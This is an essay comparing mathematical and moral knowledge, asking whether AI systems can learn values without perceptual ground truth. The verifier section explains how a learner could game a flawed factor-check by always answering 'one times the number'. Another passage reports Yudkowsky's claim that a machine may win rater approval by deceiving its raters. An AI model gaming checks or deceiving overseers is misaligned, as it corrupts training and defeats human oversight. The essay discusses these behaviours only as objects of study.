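# Mathematics, morality and the missing check: can values be learned as mathematics is learned?

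## Learning a subject whose facts cannot be seen

The mathematics analogy compares learning mathematics with learning right from wrong. Nobody has seen the number seven or wrongness itself, only groups of seven things and acts that people call wrong. Yet children and machines learn arithmetic reliably. If a learner can get mathematics right without seeing its objects, perhaps a learner can get morality right too.

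Clarke-Doane's *Moral Epistemology* (2014) traces the comparison between mathematics and morality back to Plato and describes the opposite lessons later writers have drawn from it. Hilary Putnam held that the arguments against objective truth in ethics are virtually the same as those against objective truth in mathematics, and complained that philosophers who reject them in mathematics often accept them in ethics. James Rachels argued the contrary: "In mathematics there are proofs." He thought moral facts were not open to any such familiar method.

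Putnam and Rachels were arguing about realism. A realist about a subject holds that its claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks. For example, a realist about arithmetic holds that 7 divided 91 before there were people to count, and a realist about morality holds that slavery was wrong even in societies where everybody approved of it.

### Three questions

Suppose a teacher asks a learner, who may be a child or a machine, three questions. Is there a cat in this photo? Is 91 prime? Was it wrong to break this promise? Once the learner has answered, the teacher wants to know what would show that each answer is mistaken.

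The question about the cat photo has what AI researchers would call a perceptual ground truth, meaning a correct answer that people can settle, at least in principle, by looking or measuring. This takes more work than it sounds. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that researchers have used for over a decade to score image-recognition programs. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the part used for testing and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. One photo labelled "pier" showed a suspension bridge. Another, labelled "Saharan horned viper", showed a sidewinder, which most people cannot tell from the viper, and the team settled the matter by tracing the photo to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Some of the difficulty lay in defining the labels. The team had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and they rewrote their guidelines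 repeatedly as they worked. But once people agree on what a word covers, anyone can check the label by looking at the photo again.

A prime is a whole number above 1 that no whole number divides except 1 and itself. 91 is not prime, because 7 × 13 = 91, but a learner might think it is, since it is odd, does not end in 5, and has digits that do not add up to a multiple of 3. Anyone who can multiply can check the answer, and it can even be seen by arranging 91 pebbles in 7 rows of 13. No arrangement of pebbles can show that there are infinitely many primes, but an argument can. Multiplying together the primes on any finite list and adding 1 gives a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of them. Any prime that does divide this number is therefore missing from the list, so no finite list contains every prime.

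Suppose a woman promised to help a friend move house but stayed at home with a sick neighbour instead. Some mistakes about this case are mistakes of fact. If the neighbour was well and the woman knew it, a learner who excused her has to think again. But two people who agree on who was ill, what the woman had said and what the friend lost may still disagree about whether she did wrong, and it is unclear what either of them could point to. They cannot settle the matter by looking closer or by producing a factorisation. One of them may appeal to a principle, such as that illness excuses a broken promise, but the other can doubt the principle too.

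*Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (Clarke-Doane, 2024) quotes a passage in which G. E. Moore compares errors in ethics to errors in addition. Someone who starts by adding 5 and 7 and getting 25 will get the wrong total for 5 + 7 + 9, and Moore thought people go wrong in ethics in the same way. The only difference he allowed was that it is far harder to persuade anyone of a mistake in ethics, but that difference matters a great deal to a learner who depends on correction.

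Not every moral question is as open as the one about the promise. Clarke-Doane knows of nobody who denies that burning babies for fun is wrong, just as he knows of nobody who denies that 7 is prime, apart from philosophers who think that all of morality, or all of mathematics, rests on a false assumption. So people can agree in both subjects, at least on easy cases. But they can also agree on a wrong answer. If a whole class says that 91 is prime, multiplying 7 by 13 shows the mistake, but it is much less clear what could show a whole society that something it approves of is wrong.

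### Facts, labels and verifiers

People discussing how machines learn often confuse facts, labels and verifiers. A fact is what is true. A label is the answer a person attaches to a training example, and it may be wrong. A verifier is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer without relying on the judgement of whoever proposed it.

| Question | Fact | Label | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
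| Is there a cat in this photo? | Whether the photo shows a cat | "Cat", typed by an annotator | A second person who looks at the photo |
| Is 91 prime? | Whether any whole number besides 1 and 91 divides it | "Prime", ticked by a hurried pupil | A program that multiplies the proposed factors |
| Was it wrong to break this promise? | Whether it was wrong, if realism about morality is correct | A rater's verdict | A panel of other people, whose errors nobody knows how to count |

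Labels can be wrong about the facts, as the viper example showed, and so can verifiers. Suppose a programmer wants to reward a learner for showing that numbers are not prime, and writes a check that accepts any two whole numbers whose product is the given number. The check accepts 7 × 13 for 91, but it also accepts 1 × 91, and it accepts 1 × 97 for 97, which is prime. The learner can therefore get full marks by answering "one times the number" every time, without looking for factors.

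In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) studied this problem in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check supplies the training signal. They worked out the conditions under which reward rises while correctness falls. They also showed that what trainers can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect the errors the verifier accepts. Their remedy was to audit some of the answers, using a source of information about correctness other than the verifier.

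A verifier's false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and a reliable verifier keeps that rate near zero. Anyone can find the flaw in the factor check and fix it by requiring both factors to be larger than 1. The panel that judges promises is also a verifier, since its members need not trust the learner, but it is harder to fix. Counting the wrong answers it has accepted would require another way to tell which answers were wrong, and the panel was convened because there was no other way.

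### Learning from people and learning from checks

A machine can learn from labels or from a verifier's verdicts. To train a chatbot on labels, people usually read two replies and pick the better one. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the human picks as noisy, subjective and different from one person to the next. In their running example, someone asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma, another Cyril Ramaphosa, and the annotator prefers Ramaphosa. Anyone can look up whether that answer is correct, but the reward model learns only from the annotator's preference.

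AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned Go from the results of games against itself, with the rules determining who had won. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is likely to end in catastrophe, emphasizes this example in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He notes that the program surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so, without studying any human games.

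While a learner knows less than its teachers, it hardly matters whether it is trained on their labels or with an automatic check, because the labels are usually right when the two disagree. Once the learner catches up, the labeller is sometimes the one who is wrong, but training on labels still penalises the learner for disagreeing. A program that checks a factorisation by multiplying the factors can reward one that its programmer could never have found. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, make the general point in a passage reproduced in *[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that relying on human prejudgement usually puts "an impenetrable ceiling" on performance, because the learner cannot discover strategies that its human judges fail to appreciate.

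Experiments suggest that the ceiling leaks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study from OpenAI, let a weak language model play the part of the human teacher. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label fresh examples, and trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also trained the strong model on correct answers. Their measure was the share of the gap that the strong pupil closed:

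(pupil's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − weak teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the pupil 75%, and the same strong model 90% when trained on correct answers instead, the pupil has closed half the gap. GPT-4 typically closed about half the gap on language tasks when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2, which is several generations older. Adding a training term that favoured confident predictions raised the figure to nearly 80%. Results were much poorer when the task was predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

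So a pupil can outdo its teacher. Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong model already has much of the relevant knowledge, and that the labels only need to draw it out. This is encouraging for anyone hoping to teach machines morality with imperfect human teachers. But the team could tell that the pupil had done better only because they had correct answers to score it against. Some of their language datasets concerned ethics, where the correct answers must have been other people's verdicts. If a machine learned to judge promises better than its teachers, this kind of scoring would count its improvements as errors.

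### Proof and the open question

Mathematics has a way around this difficulty. Mathematicians start from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and derive theorems from them. The argument above about lists of primes is an informal proof, the kind mathematicians write to convince experts that a result follows. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each either an axiom or derived from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. Programs called proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, do this checking, which gives mathematics a verifier even though its facts cannot be observed.

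In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He wants checks that take seconds, run on many answers at once, closely track the quality of an answer and allow answers to be ranked. His first requirement is "objective truth", which he explains as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. But people can agree and still be wrong, as the class that shouted "prime" was. People also already agree on the answers to easy moral questions.

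Mathematics is a clear case of reliable learning without perceptual ground truth. This could mean that learners can do without perception in general, or only where they have proof. If the reliability comes entirely from proof, the analogy offers little to morality, which has no comparable method of proof. Yet people added and multiplied correctly for thousands of years before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic, and children learn that 7 + 5 = 12 without deriving it. Something other than formal proof kept them right, perhaps the need for sums to be consistent with one another, or the money merchants lost when they added badly. It is harder to say whether moral learning has anything similar to draw on.

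Whether values can be learned as mathematics is learned matters to a dispute about AI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that there is no reliable sensory ground truth about whether a machine's output is what its makers wanted, because a machine can also win approval by deceiving the people who give it. He adds that human raters make systematic errors, which a machine that learns faithfully from them will learn too. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, is more hopeful. Machines have learned what human faces look like so well that the faces they generate almost never lack a nose, and she thinks they may learn human values just as closely. But faces, like the cat, can be photographed, and people are very good at spotting one that is wrong. Mathematics would be a better precedent for her purpose, because its facts cannot be seen. If learners can acquire moral concepts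 as they acquire mathematical ones, the lack of sensory ground truth is not enough to show that human values are hard to teach.

A machine with those concepts might still not act on them. It could know that breaking the promise was wrong and break it anyway. Yudkowsky argues separately that reality "hits back" at a false belief, because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but does not hit back at a wrong aim in this way.

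## The companions-in-guilt argument

A companions-in-guilt argument defends morality against an objection by showing that the same objection would also undermine another subject that nobody wants to give up. The name comes from J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he defended what philosophers now call the moral error theory, which holds that people try to state facts when they make moral judgements, but that there are no such facts. He thought objective values would have to be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. He advised his opponents "to look for companions in guilt", as quoted in Cowie and Cosker-Rowland's *Introduction* to a 2019 collection on the strategy.

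Samuel Clarke was already making this kind of argument in the early eighteenth century, when he compared a man who denies that he ought to save an innocent life with one who denies that a square is double a triangle of the same base and height. Mackie took his version from a later moral philosopher, Richard Price. As Nesseler notes in a thesis on Price, Mackie called it "an important counter to the argument from queerness", where "queerness" means the strangeness of values. Price had pointed out that our ideas of number and causation, like our moral ideas, do not come from the senses. Mackie answered that experience could explain most such ideas, and that we should reject any it could not explain, along with objective values.

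The argument has four steps:

1. The objection to moral facts rests on a general principle.
2. That principle also condemns another subject.
3. We should not give up the other subject.
4. So the principle is false, and the objection fails.

Wide disagreement about morality is not enough to show that there are no moral facts. People also disagree about the age of the earth, which scientists put at about 4.5 billion years and some creationists at about 6,000, but neither side concludes that the earth has no age.

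Christopher Cowie's 2018 survey, *Companions in Guilt Arguments in Metaethics*, offers two tests for any argument of this kind. The first is whether the other subject shares the feature held against morality, and the second is how much we would lose by giving that subject up. Mathematics and reasons for belief, the two companions that matter most here, get different results on these tests.

### Mathematics as the companion

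Putnam wrote on the first page of *Ethics Without Ontology* (2004) that the arguments against realism in ethics and in mathematics are "virtually identical". According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that value judgements can be objective without an ontology of values, meaning a special class of things for them to describe. He was not proposing that moral facts concern invisible objects, as many people suppose mathematical facts do. He thought ontology was obsolete in logic and mathematics as well.

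"Virtually identical" goes too far, because only some of the objections to moral realism also apply to mathematics. One that does is the question of how anyone could know facts that have no effects, which Paul Benacerraf and Hartry Field raised about numbers. But Clarke-Doane points out that moral judgement seems to be tied to motivation in a way that mathematical judgement is not. Someone can agree that 91 is not prime without feeling moved to do anything, but it is more puzzling if she agrees that she ought to keep her promise and feels no motivation to keep it. Some philosophers conclude that moral judgements are not beliefs, and the comparison with mathematics does not answer their argument.

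Even where morality and mathematics share a problem, a critic can accept the comparison and still reject moral facts. Both sides may agree that if the objection defeats moral facts, it defeats mathematical facts too. A defender who is sure of mathematics concludes that the objection fails, but a critic who is sure of the objection can doubt mathematical facts as well. Cowie and Cosker-Rowland observe that the choice depends on how the case for moral scepticism compares in strength with the case against mathematical scepticism.

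Field, an error theorist about mathematics, shows that the critic's choice is a real option. On his view there are no numbers, so the sentence "there is a prime number between 6 and 8" is strictly false, and scientists who talk about numbers are using shorthand for theories that could do without them. This position is hard to defend, because Field has to show that science can get by on those other theories, but it is coherent. He can still do sums and agree with other people about which theorems follow from which axioms. When people say they could never give up mathematics, they are probably thinking of results such as 7 × 13 = 91 and their uses. Field instead gives up realism about numbers, which few people outside philosophy would miss.

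### Reasons for belief as the companion

Error theorists usually object to a feature of morality that numbers lack. A person's reason to buy blueberry muffins disappears if she stops liking them, but someone who sees a child drowning has a reason to help whatever she wants. Philosophers call the second kind of reason categorical. Error theorists hold that moral judgements presuppose categorical reasons and that there are none, often because they think every reason depends on a desire or a social convention.

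Terence Cuneo replied in *The Normative Web* (2007) that reasons for belief are categorical too. Cosker-Rowland, in *Moral Error Theory and the Argument from Epistemic Reasons* (2013), uses the example of dinosaur bones, which give everyone a reason to believe that dinosaurs once roamed the earth, even people who would prefer not to believe it. If there are no categorical reasons, then nobody has a reason to believe anything. Cuneo concluded that nobody would then have a reason to believe the error theory, no belief would be more justified than any other, and there could be no arguments for anything. He doubted that Mackie would have accepted this, since Mackie "believed in the power of argument and reason".

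Cosker-Rowland's own argument needs only one example of knowledge. Anyone who knows something is justified in believing it, and anyone justified in believing something has a reason to believe it. People who believe that there is thought surely know that there is. So there is at least one reason for belief, and if such reasons are categorical, the error theorist's principle is false.

Reasons for belief are much harder to abandon than mathematics. Field can argue against the existence of numbers without relying on any, but a philosopher who argues that there are no reasons to believe anything seems to be offering one. Bart Streumer nonetheless accepts an error theory about both moral reasons and reasons for belief. As *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2023) recounts, he defends it partly by arguing that we cannot believe it.

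Other critics say that reasons for belief are not categorical. David Papineau compares them to a chess player's reasons for moving the queen, which carry no authority outside the game. Another proposal is that they depend on the believer's desires, since true beliefs usually help people get what they want. Cosker-Rowland objects with the example of Ella, who is very fragile and wants only to be content. She has excellent evidence that her father has cancer, and believing it would make her miserable. If reasons for belief depended on her desires, the evidence would give her no reason to believe that he is ill. Most of us would say it gives her some reason, even if she has stronger reasons not to think about it.

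Cowie (2016), in *Good News for Moral Error Theorists*, suggests a subtler reply, which is to accept that there is evidence but reject categorical reasons for belief. If a departure board shows that the train to London leaves at 08:25, an error theorist can agree that the board makes this departure time more probable while denying that anyone has a categorical reason to believe it. Likewise, she can say that there is evidence for her own theory, and that it may be true, though nobody has a categorical reason to believe it. The charge of self-defeat then loses most of its force. A defender of morality might insist that a reason for belief simply is a piece of evidence. Cowie replies that facts about what raises the probability of what are not especially mysterious, so reasons for belief would no longer face the same objection as moral reasons.

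This reply works only if evidence can be explained without the kind of standard that the error theorist wanted to do without, and it is not clear that it can. Cowie's own survey raises the question of how probable a claim must be before it is reasonable to believe it. "Probable enough that believing it is permissible" is a natural answer, but it brings back that kind of standard. Campbell (2017), in *Companions in Guilt Arguments and Moore's Paradox*, adds that there is something absurd about saying "I have evidence that p but no reason to believe it". He likens it to G. E. Moore's example of a person who asserts something and adds that he does not believe it. The sentence does sound odd, but nearly everyone who hears it wants true beliefs, and that desire might be enough to explain the oddness.

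### Cowie's dilemma

Two years earlier, Cowie (2014), in *Why Companions in Guilt Arguments Won't Work*, had granted that reasons for belief exist and that they share every feature of moral reasons that troubles error theorists. He still thought the argument fails when someone asks why we should keep accepting that there are reasons for belief.

Perhaps we should keep reasons for belief because denying them is self-defeating. Denying moral reasons is not self-defeating, so this defence does not extend to morality. It shows only that we have to accept some categorical reasons, even though they remain just as strange. Moral reasons would be as doubtful as before, and so would reasons for belief without this defence.

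Perhaps, instead, we should keep accepting that there are reasons for belief because some beliefs are obviously better justified than others. A defender of morality can then say that torturing babies for fun is obviously wrong. But that is a direct argument against the error theory, and the comparison with belief adds nothing to it.

Cowie thinks this dilemma defeats every companion, and it would apply to mathematics too. If we trust mathematics because it has proofs, or because physics needs it, the comparison helps morality only if morality has something similar. If it does, its defenders should point to that instead of to mathematics. Cowie supports his case with a comparison to philosophers who are suspicious of abstract objects but accept numbers because science cannot do without them. These philosophers remain doubtful about sets that science does not need.

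*The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* answers with a story about ghosts. Alice does not believe in ghosts or ghouls, because they are spooky and spooky things do not exist. Then science establishes that there are ghosts. If Alice still rejects ghouls because spooky things do not exist, she is being unreasonable, since she now believes in a spooky thing. She needs a new argument against ghouls. Similarly, an error theorist who admits one kind of categorical reason can no longer reject moral reasons by claiming that no reasons are categorical.

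Cosker-Rowland (2016), in *Rescuing Companions in Guilt Arguments*, goes further and argues that moral reasons and reasons for belief are the same relation, applied to actions in one case and beliefs in the other. Accepting moral reasons therefore means accepting more of a familiar kind of thing, which is much less objectionable than accepting a new kind. Suppose you come home from a remote island and find that your young daughter knows how many people live there, when they got the internet and what they like to eat, and you know that nothing explains this. You should stop expecting her to get further questions about the island wrong, though you should still doubt clairvoyants in general.

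How far this helps depends on whether moral and epistemic reasons involve the same relation. They may, but nobody claims that being prime and being wrong are a single relation, so a defender who relies on mathematics can only offer it as a counterexample. That works well against a flat ban on facts that nobody can observe, since one exception refutes it. But an error theorist can retreat to the presumption that we should doubt such facts until we have some independent support for them. *The Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* rejects a similar retreat in the case of categorical reasons, on the ground that a metaphysical principle is not a piece of evidence that further evidence can outweigh. *No Perils of Rejecting the Parity Argument* (2025) maintains that such objections will hardly move anyone who already rejects categorical reasons. For mathematics, at least, the presumption seems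 reasonable. It would let us accept numbers on the strength of proof or science and still doubt moral facts until they have support of their own.

### From possible facts to learnable ones

Even if the replies to Cowie succeed, the defender of morality has defeated an objection without learning which of its steps was wrong, and she still has no account of what moral facts are or how people discover them. She may also face other objections. Richard Joyce complains that companions-in-guilt arguments confuse the error theory with one argument for it, as if a believer who had answered the problem of evil thought she had refuted atheism. The 2019 collection's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews replies that nearly all error theorists rely mainly on the strangeness of moral facts, so losing this argument would seriously damage their case. That seems right, but weakening the case against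 moral facts does not show that there are any.

T. M. Scanlon has tried to supply the missing method. He holds that we discover truths in both mathematics and morality "simply by thinking about these subjects in the right way". He believes that anyone who thinks properly about the axiom of pairing, on which any two sets have a set containing just those two, will find it obviously true, and that we might conclude in the same way that extreme pain is bad for the person who suffers it. But if two people reach opposite verdicts on the woman who stayed with her sick neighbour, telling them to think in the right way will not help them find out which of them has not.

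Whether a subject has real facts and whether people can learn it are separate questions. Field denies that numbers exist, yet he would mark a pupil's factorisations by multiplying, as a believer in numbers would. Moral realism could be true even if a teacher had no way to mark answers about promises. At most, the comparison with mathematics shows that the case for moral facts is in principle no worse than the case for mathematical facts, which does not establish that anyone can learn moral facts in practice.

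A famous mathematical dispute shows what a learner needs besides facts. In 1990 a reader asked the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant about a game show in which one of three doors hides a car and the others hide goats. The contestant picks a door. The host, who knows where the car is, opens a different door to reveal a goat, then offers the contestant the chance to switch. Vos Savant advised switching, which wins two times out of three because it loses only when the first pick was right. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote to say she was wrong, and her further arguments did not settle the dispute. According to *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (Cosker-Rowland, 2019), the controversy died down only after vos Savant and the magazine compiled the results of about 1,000 school experiments.

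People could count the cars without deciding whether numbers exist. Cosker-Rowland discusses the case while defending Sarah McGrath, who argues that controversial moral questions have no independent check of this kind. We can recognise a good weather forecaster by comparing her past forecasts with the weather. To recognise a good judge of broken promises in the same way, we would need a list of correct verdicts that people on both sides already accepted.

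## How could beliefs match facts that cause nothing?

A weather forecaster can improve because the weather affects her. If she forecasts sun and it rains, she sees the rain. A merchant who adds badly loses money, but the numbers themselves have no effect on him. If mathematical realism is true, there are facts about numbers that have never affected anyone, and moral realism seems to imply the same about wrongness. Yet realists believe that people get many of these facts right, and the access challenge is the demand to explain how they could. Philosophers also call it the Benacerraf–Field challenge, after the two philosophers who pressed it against mathematical realism.

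### Benacerraf and the causes of knowledge

In *Mathematical Truth* (1973), Paul Benacerraf made two demands of any account of mathematical truth. The first was that sentences of the same form should be true in the same way. "There is a bakery between the church and the bank" is true only if there is a bakery, so "there is a prime number between 6 and 8" should be true only if there is a number. The second was that the account should fit a reasonable account of how people know things. He thought almost every existing theory met one demand at the expense of the other.

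The conflict comes from Benacerraf's view of knowledge. In his example, Hermione knows that she is holding a black truffle because she sees it, and seeing is a causal process. He generalised from such cases that to know a sentence is true, a person must stand in some causal relation to the things it is about. "7 is prime" is about the number 7, but numbers, as realists usually conceive of them, are outside space and time and cause nothing. If both views are right, nobody knows that 7 is prime. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge*, Benacerraf still accepted that people have mathematical knowledge, and he hoped that someone would find a theory that met both demands.

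Critics attacked the causal theory of knowledge. Alvin Goldman, who had proposed it, meant it only for empirical knowledge and later abandoned it. John Burgess and Gideon Rosen objected that it rules out knowledge of the future, since tomorrow's events have not caused anything yet. David Lewis thought that mathematics refutes the theory, because people plainly know some mathematics. Few philosophers now accept Benacerraf's argument as he gave it, but *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?* (Clarke-Doane, 2016) reports wide agreement that he had found a real difficulty.

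### Field's version

Hartry Field restated the difficulty in *Realism, Mathematics, and Modality* (1989) without relying on any theory of knowledge. He granted the realist that numbers exist, that the standard theories about them are true, and that people may have good reasons to believe those theories. He then pointed out that nearly every mathematical sentence that most mathematicians accept is true. This can hardly be luck, so something ought to explain it.

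Part of the explanation is easy, since mathematicians accept most theorems because someone has proved them from axioms. We still have to explain why the axioms they accept are true. Field thought he could explain why the axioms are consistent, since mathematicians revise axioms that they find lead to a contradiction. But consistent axioms can still be false, just as a witness's consistent story can be.

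Field argues that explaining why mathematical beliefs match the facts appears impossible in principle, even if realists may rely on mathematics to do it. If so, he argues, that tends to undermine belief in mathematical objects, whatever reasons people had for it. He does not ask for the full explanation now, since people were right to trust their eyes for thousands of years before anyone knew how eyes work. Nor does he ask realists to convince someone who doubts all of mathematics. They may rely on mathematics just as biologists rely on things they have seen when they explain why vision is reliable.

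Burgess and Rosen tried to reduce the number of matches between belief and fact that need explaining. Mathematicians can derive most of their subject from a theory of sets, so perhaps the only match to explain is that the full hierarchy of sets exists and people believe that it does. One match is less remarkable than thousands, but it is not very reassuring if that match is a lucky guess on which everything else depends. Øystein Linnebo questioned whether the explanation has to be causal. Every consistent theory in first-order logic is true in some structure, and logicians can explain this correlation without mentioning causes.

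Nutting (2018), in *Benacerraf, Field, and the agreement of mathematicians*, argues that Field's challenge is partly a new form of Benacerraf's and partly a puzzle for everyone. Even Field, who thinks there are no numbers, has to explain the remarkable agreement among mathematicians.

### Mackie, Street and moral luck

J. L. Mackie raised a similar worry about objective values in 1977. He wrote that if such values existed, we would need an account of how anyone could know them, and he did not think realists had a believable one.

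Sharon Street added a history of where moral beliefs come from. Parents who thought it good to look after their children left more descendants than parents who did not. We can explain why people think so today by what the belief led parents to do, without supposing that it is true. Our concepts alone also put almost no limit on what the moral truth could have been. Street concludes that a realist must hold that evolution gave people true moral beliefs "as a matter of sheer luck".

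Charles Darwin wrote that if people had been reared under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

Street directs her argument at moral realism, while Richard Joyce uses a similar one against moral beliefs themselves. Clarke-Doane, in *Debunking Arguments*, thinks Joyce has the better target. If a man told you about a new species of bird and you then learned that he was a pathological liar, you would stop believing in the species, but you would not conclude that facts about birds depend on what people think.

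The evolutionary history may also be wrong. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* (2020) raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses that Street and Joyce rely on. But moral beliefs must have some origin, and a cultural history that never mentioned moral truth would raise the same question.

### Having reasons and being reliable

Giving reasons for a belief is different from explaining why beliefs of that sort tend to be true. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have confused the two.

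Mark Colyvan answers Field by pointing out that scientists test mathematics along with the theories that use it. Perhaps this gives people a good reason to believe mathematics, but it doesn't explain how their beliefs came to match the facts about numbers. The gap is clear in logic, where every logical truth follows from any explanation, including the explanation of why people believe that truth. Nobody would accept this as an account of why people are good at logic.

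The girl in Cosker-Rowland's island story also earned trust without an explanation, but her parent had been to the island and could check what she said. Nobody can check the axioms by observing numbers directly, which may be why a missing explanation is more worrying in mathematics than in her case.

The confusion also affects arguments against morality. Scientists do not seem to need moral facts to explain anything they observe. If so, morality lacks one kind of support that mathematics may have. But Street's argument needs the further conclusion that nobody could explain why moral beliefs are reliable, and that does not follow.

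Philosophers disagree about what Field's challenge targets. Clarke-Doane reads it as threatening the justification of beliefs such as 2 + 3 = 5. Nutting sides with David Liggins, who argues that the challenge is not about justification. She thinks it targets the philosophical view that numbers are abstract objects, which a person can reject while still believing that 2 + 3 = 5.

### One principle for both subjects?

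If mathematics and morality face the same challenge, some general principle should explain why. Clarke-Doane looked for one in 2014. Each of his candidates begins "It appears in principle impossible to explain the reliability of our beliefs that…" and then specifies a group of beliefs.

| Principle | Beliefs it covers | Clarke-Doane's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| #0 | Those that are about objects that cause nothing and ascribe properties that cause nothing | Plausible, but does not cover morality |
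| #1 | Those that ascribe properties that cause nothing | Too broad, since it covers beliefs about restaurants |
| #2 | Those that ascribe properties that cause nothing and do not supervene on properties that cause things | Plausible, but covers neither subject |
| #3 | Those that ascribe properties that cause nothing and whose distribution does not follow, by concepts alone, from the distribution of properties that cause things | Covers both subjects, but leads to #4 |
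| #4 | The same as #3, but also where it does not follow by concepts alone that anything has the property | Too broad, since it covers restaurants again |

Principle #0 fits mathematics well, because neither the number 7 nor its being prime causes anything. But the belief that a woman wronged her friend by breaking a promise is about the woman, who causes many things. Only the wrongness of what she did might cause nothing.

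Principle #1 therefore drops the requirement about objects. But being a restaurant arguably causes nothing either, since the cooks, the food and the paying customers cause all the effects. Nobody concludes that our reliability about restaurants is inexplicable. If the Diner had not been a restaurant, people would not have paid to eat there, and George, who lives nearby, would not have believed that it was one.

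Philosophers say that being a restaurant supervenes on other properties, meaning that two things could not differ in whether they are restaurants without also differing in those other properties. Principle #2 makes an exception for such cases. But nearly everyone thinks that wrongness supervenes too. If one broken promise was wrong and another was not, they must differ in some other way, such as a sick neighbour in one case. Mathematical facts supervene trivially, because they never vary.

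Principle #3 comes closest to Street's worry. Someone who knows that the Diner sells cooked meals to people at its tables, but still wonders whether it is a restaurant, seems not to understand the word. But two people who both know what "wrong" means can agree on everything that happened between the woman and her friend and still disagree about whether she did wrong. Clarke-Doane thinks the same is true of many mathematical claims, since competent mathematicians have rejected even some basic axioms. So this principle does cover both morality and mathematics.

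He still rejects it. Some philosophers believe that there are only particles in various arrangements, and no restaurants. They may be mistaken, but they seem to understand the word "restaurant", so it does not follow from concepts alone that there are any restaurants. A defender of Principle #3 could reply that wondering whether there are restaurants is different from wondering which places are restaurants.

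Clarke-Doane answers that one worry can always be turned into the other. Instead of imagining that wrongness belongs to different acts, we can imagine that nothing is wrong and that those different acts have a property otherwise just like wrongness. He concludes that anyone who accepts Principle #3 should accept Principle #4, which would undermine our beliefs about restaurants.

He ran out of candidates and tentatively concluded that moral realism may face no challenge as serious as the one facing mathematical realism. Someone might reject mathematical realism because of the access challenge and keep moral realism, but he could not see how to do the reverse.

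This seems too generous to morality. Causal contact with the woman who broke her promise tells us what she did, but it doesn't explain how anyone knows that it was wrong. Clarke-Doane himself argued in 2016 that Field's problem does not arise from abstract objects. The problem seems to require only facts that are independent of human minds and language, and moral facts are independent in this way if realists are right. The comparison with restaurants is also strained. People who deny that there are restaurants still know where to go for dinner, but two people who disagree about the promise disagree about what the woman should have done. Even so, Clarke-Doane has shown how hard it is to state a principle that rules out moral knowledge without ruling out knowledge of ordinary things.

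### One lion and another lion

Joyce believes that his argument does not undermine arithmetic. Natural selection may have given people an inborn belief that 1 + 1 = 2, but he cannot see how the belief would have helped them unless it was true. Suppose one lion is to the left of some bushes and another is to the right. A person who thinks that 1 + 1 = 2 stays hidden, while someone who thinks that 1 + 1 = 0 walks out and gets eaten. It seems that we can explain these outcomes only by assuming that 1 + 1 really is 2. By contrast, the belief that it is wrong to kill one's children keeps children alive whether or not it is true.

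Clarke-Doane replied in *Morality and Mathematics* (2012) that the challenge applies equally to mathematical realism. What matters to the person in the bushes is lions, and logicians can count lions without mentioning numbers. "There is exactly one F" becomes:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀z (Fz → z = x))

In words, something is F, and anything that is F is that same thing. "There are exactly two Fs" becomes:

∃x ∃y (Fx ∧ Fy ∧ x ≠ y ∧ ∀z (Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

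Neither formula refers to a number. It is a truth of logic that if there is exactly one lion on the left, exactly one on the right, and no lion on both sides, then there are exactly two lions on the left or right. This is enough to explain why the cautious person survived. Even if 1 + 1 were 0, people who believed it was 2 would still have expected two lions and lived longer.

Joyce wrote that his argument would be absurd if it also undermined the belief that 1 + 1 = 2. He later called arithmetic a passing illustration, as Clarke-Doane reports, and maintained that his argument does not undermine too many beliefs even if the illustration fails.

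Matthew Braddock, Andreas Mogensen and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that a logical truth about lions explains only what happens with lions. Believing that 1 + 1 = 2 also helps with cliffs, and we need to explain why it helps in general. Clarke-Doane suggests using a more powerful logic that can generalise over all properties, but he admits that many philosophers find knowledge of that logic about as mysterious as knowledge of arithmetic. He also suggests a template with blanks for "lion", "left" and "right", which gives a logical truth however we fill them in. That avoids the stronger logic, though critics may still want to know what all the filled-in versions have in common, which a believer in numbers can explain by the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

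In *Debunking, Supervenience, and Hume's Principle*, Leng doubts that we can imagine arithmetic being different while the lions stay the same. Hume's Principle states that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs and Gs can be paired off one to one. Leng argues that nothing would count as a number unless it satisfied this principle. Together with the usual definitions of 0, 1, 2 and addition, the principle links sums to collections of things. If 1 + 1 were 0, one lion and another lion would make no lions, and there would be no reason to hide. The full principle implies that there are infinitely many numbers, which a few mathematicians deny, but Leng needs only a weaker version without that implication.

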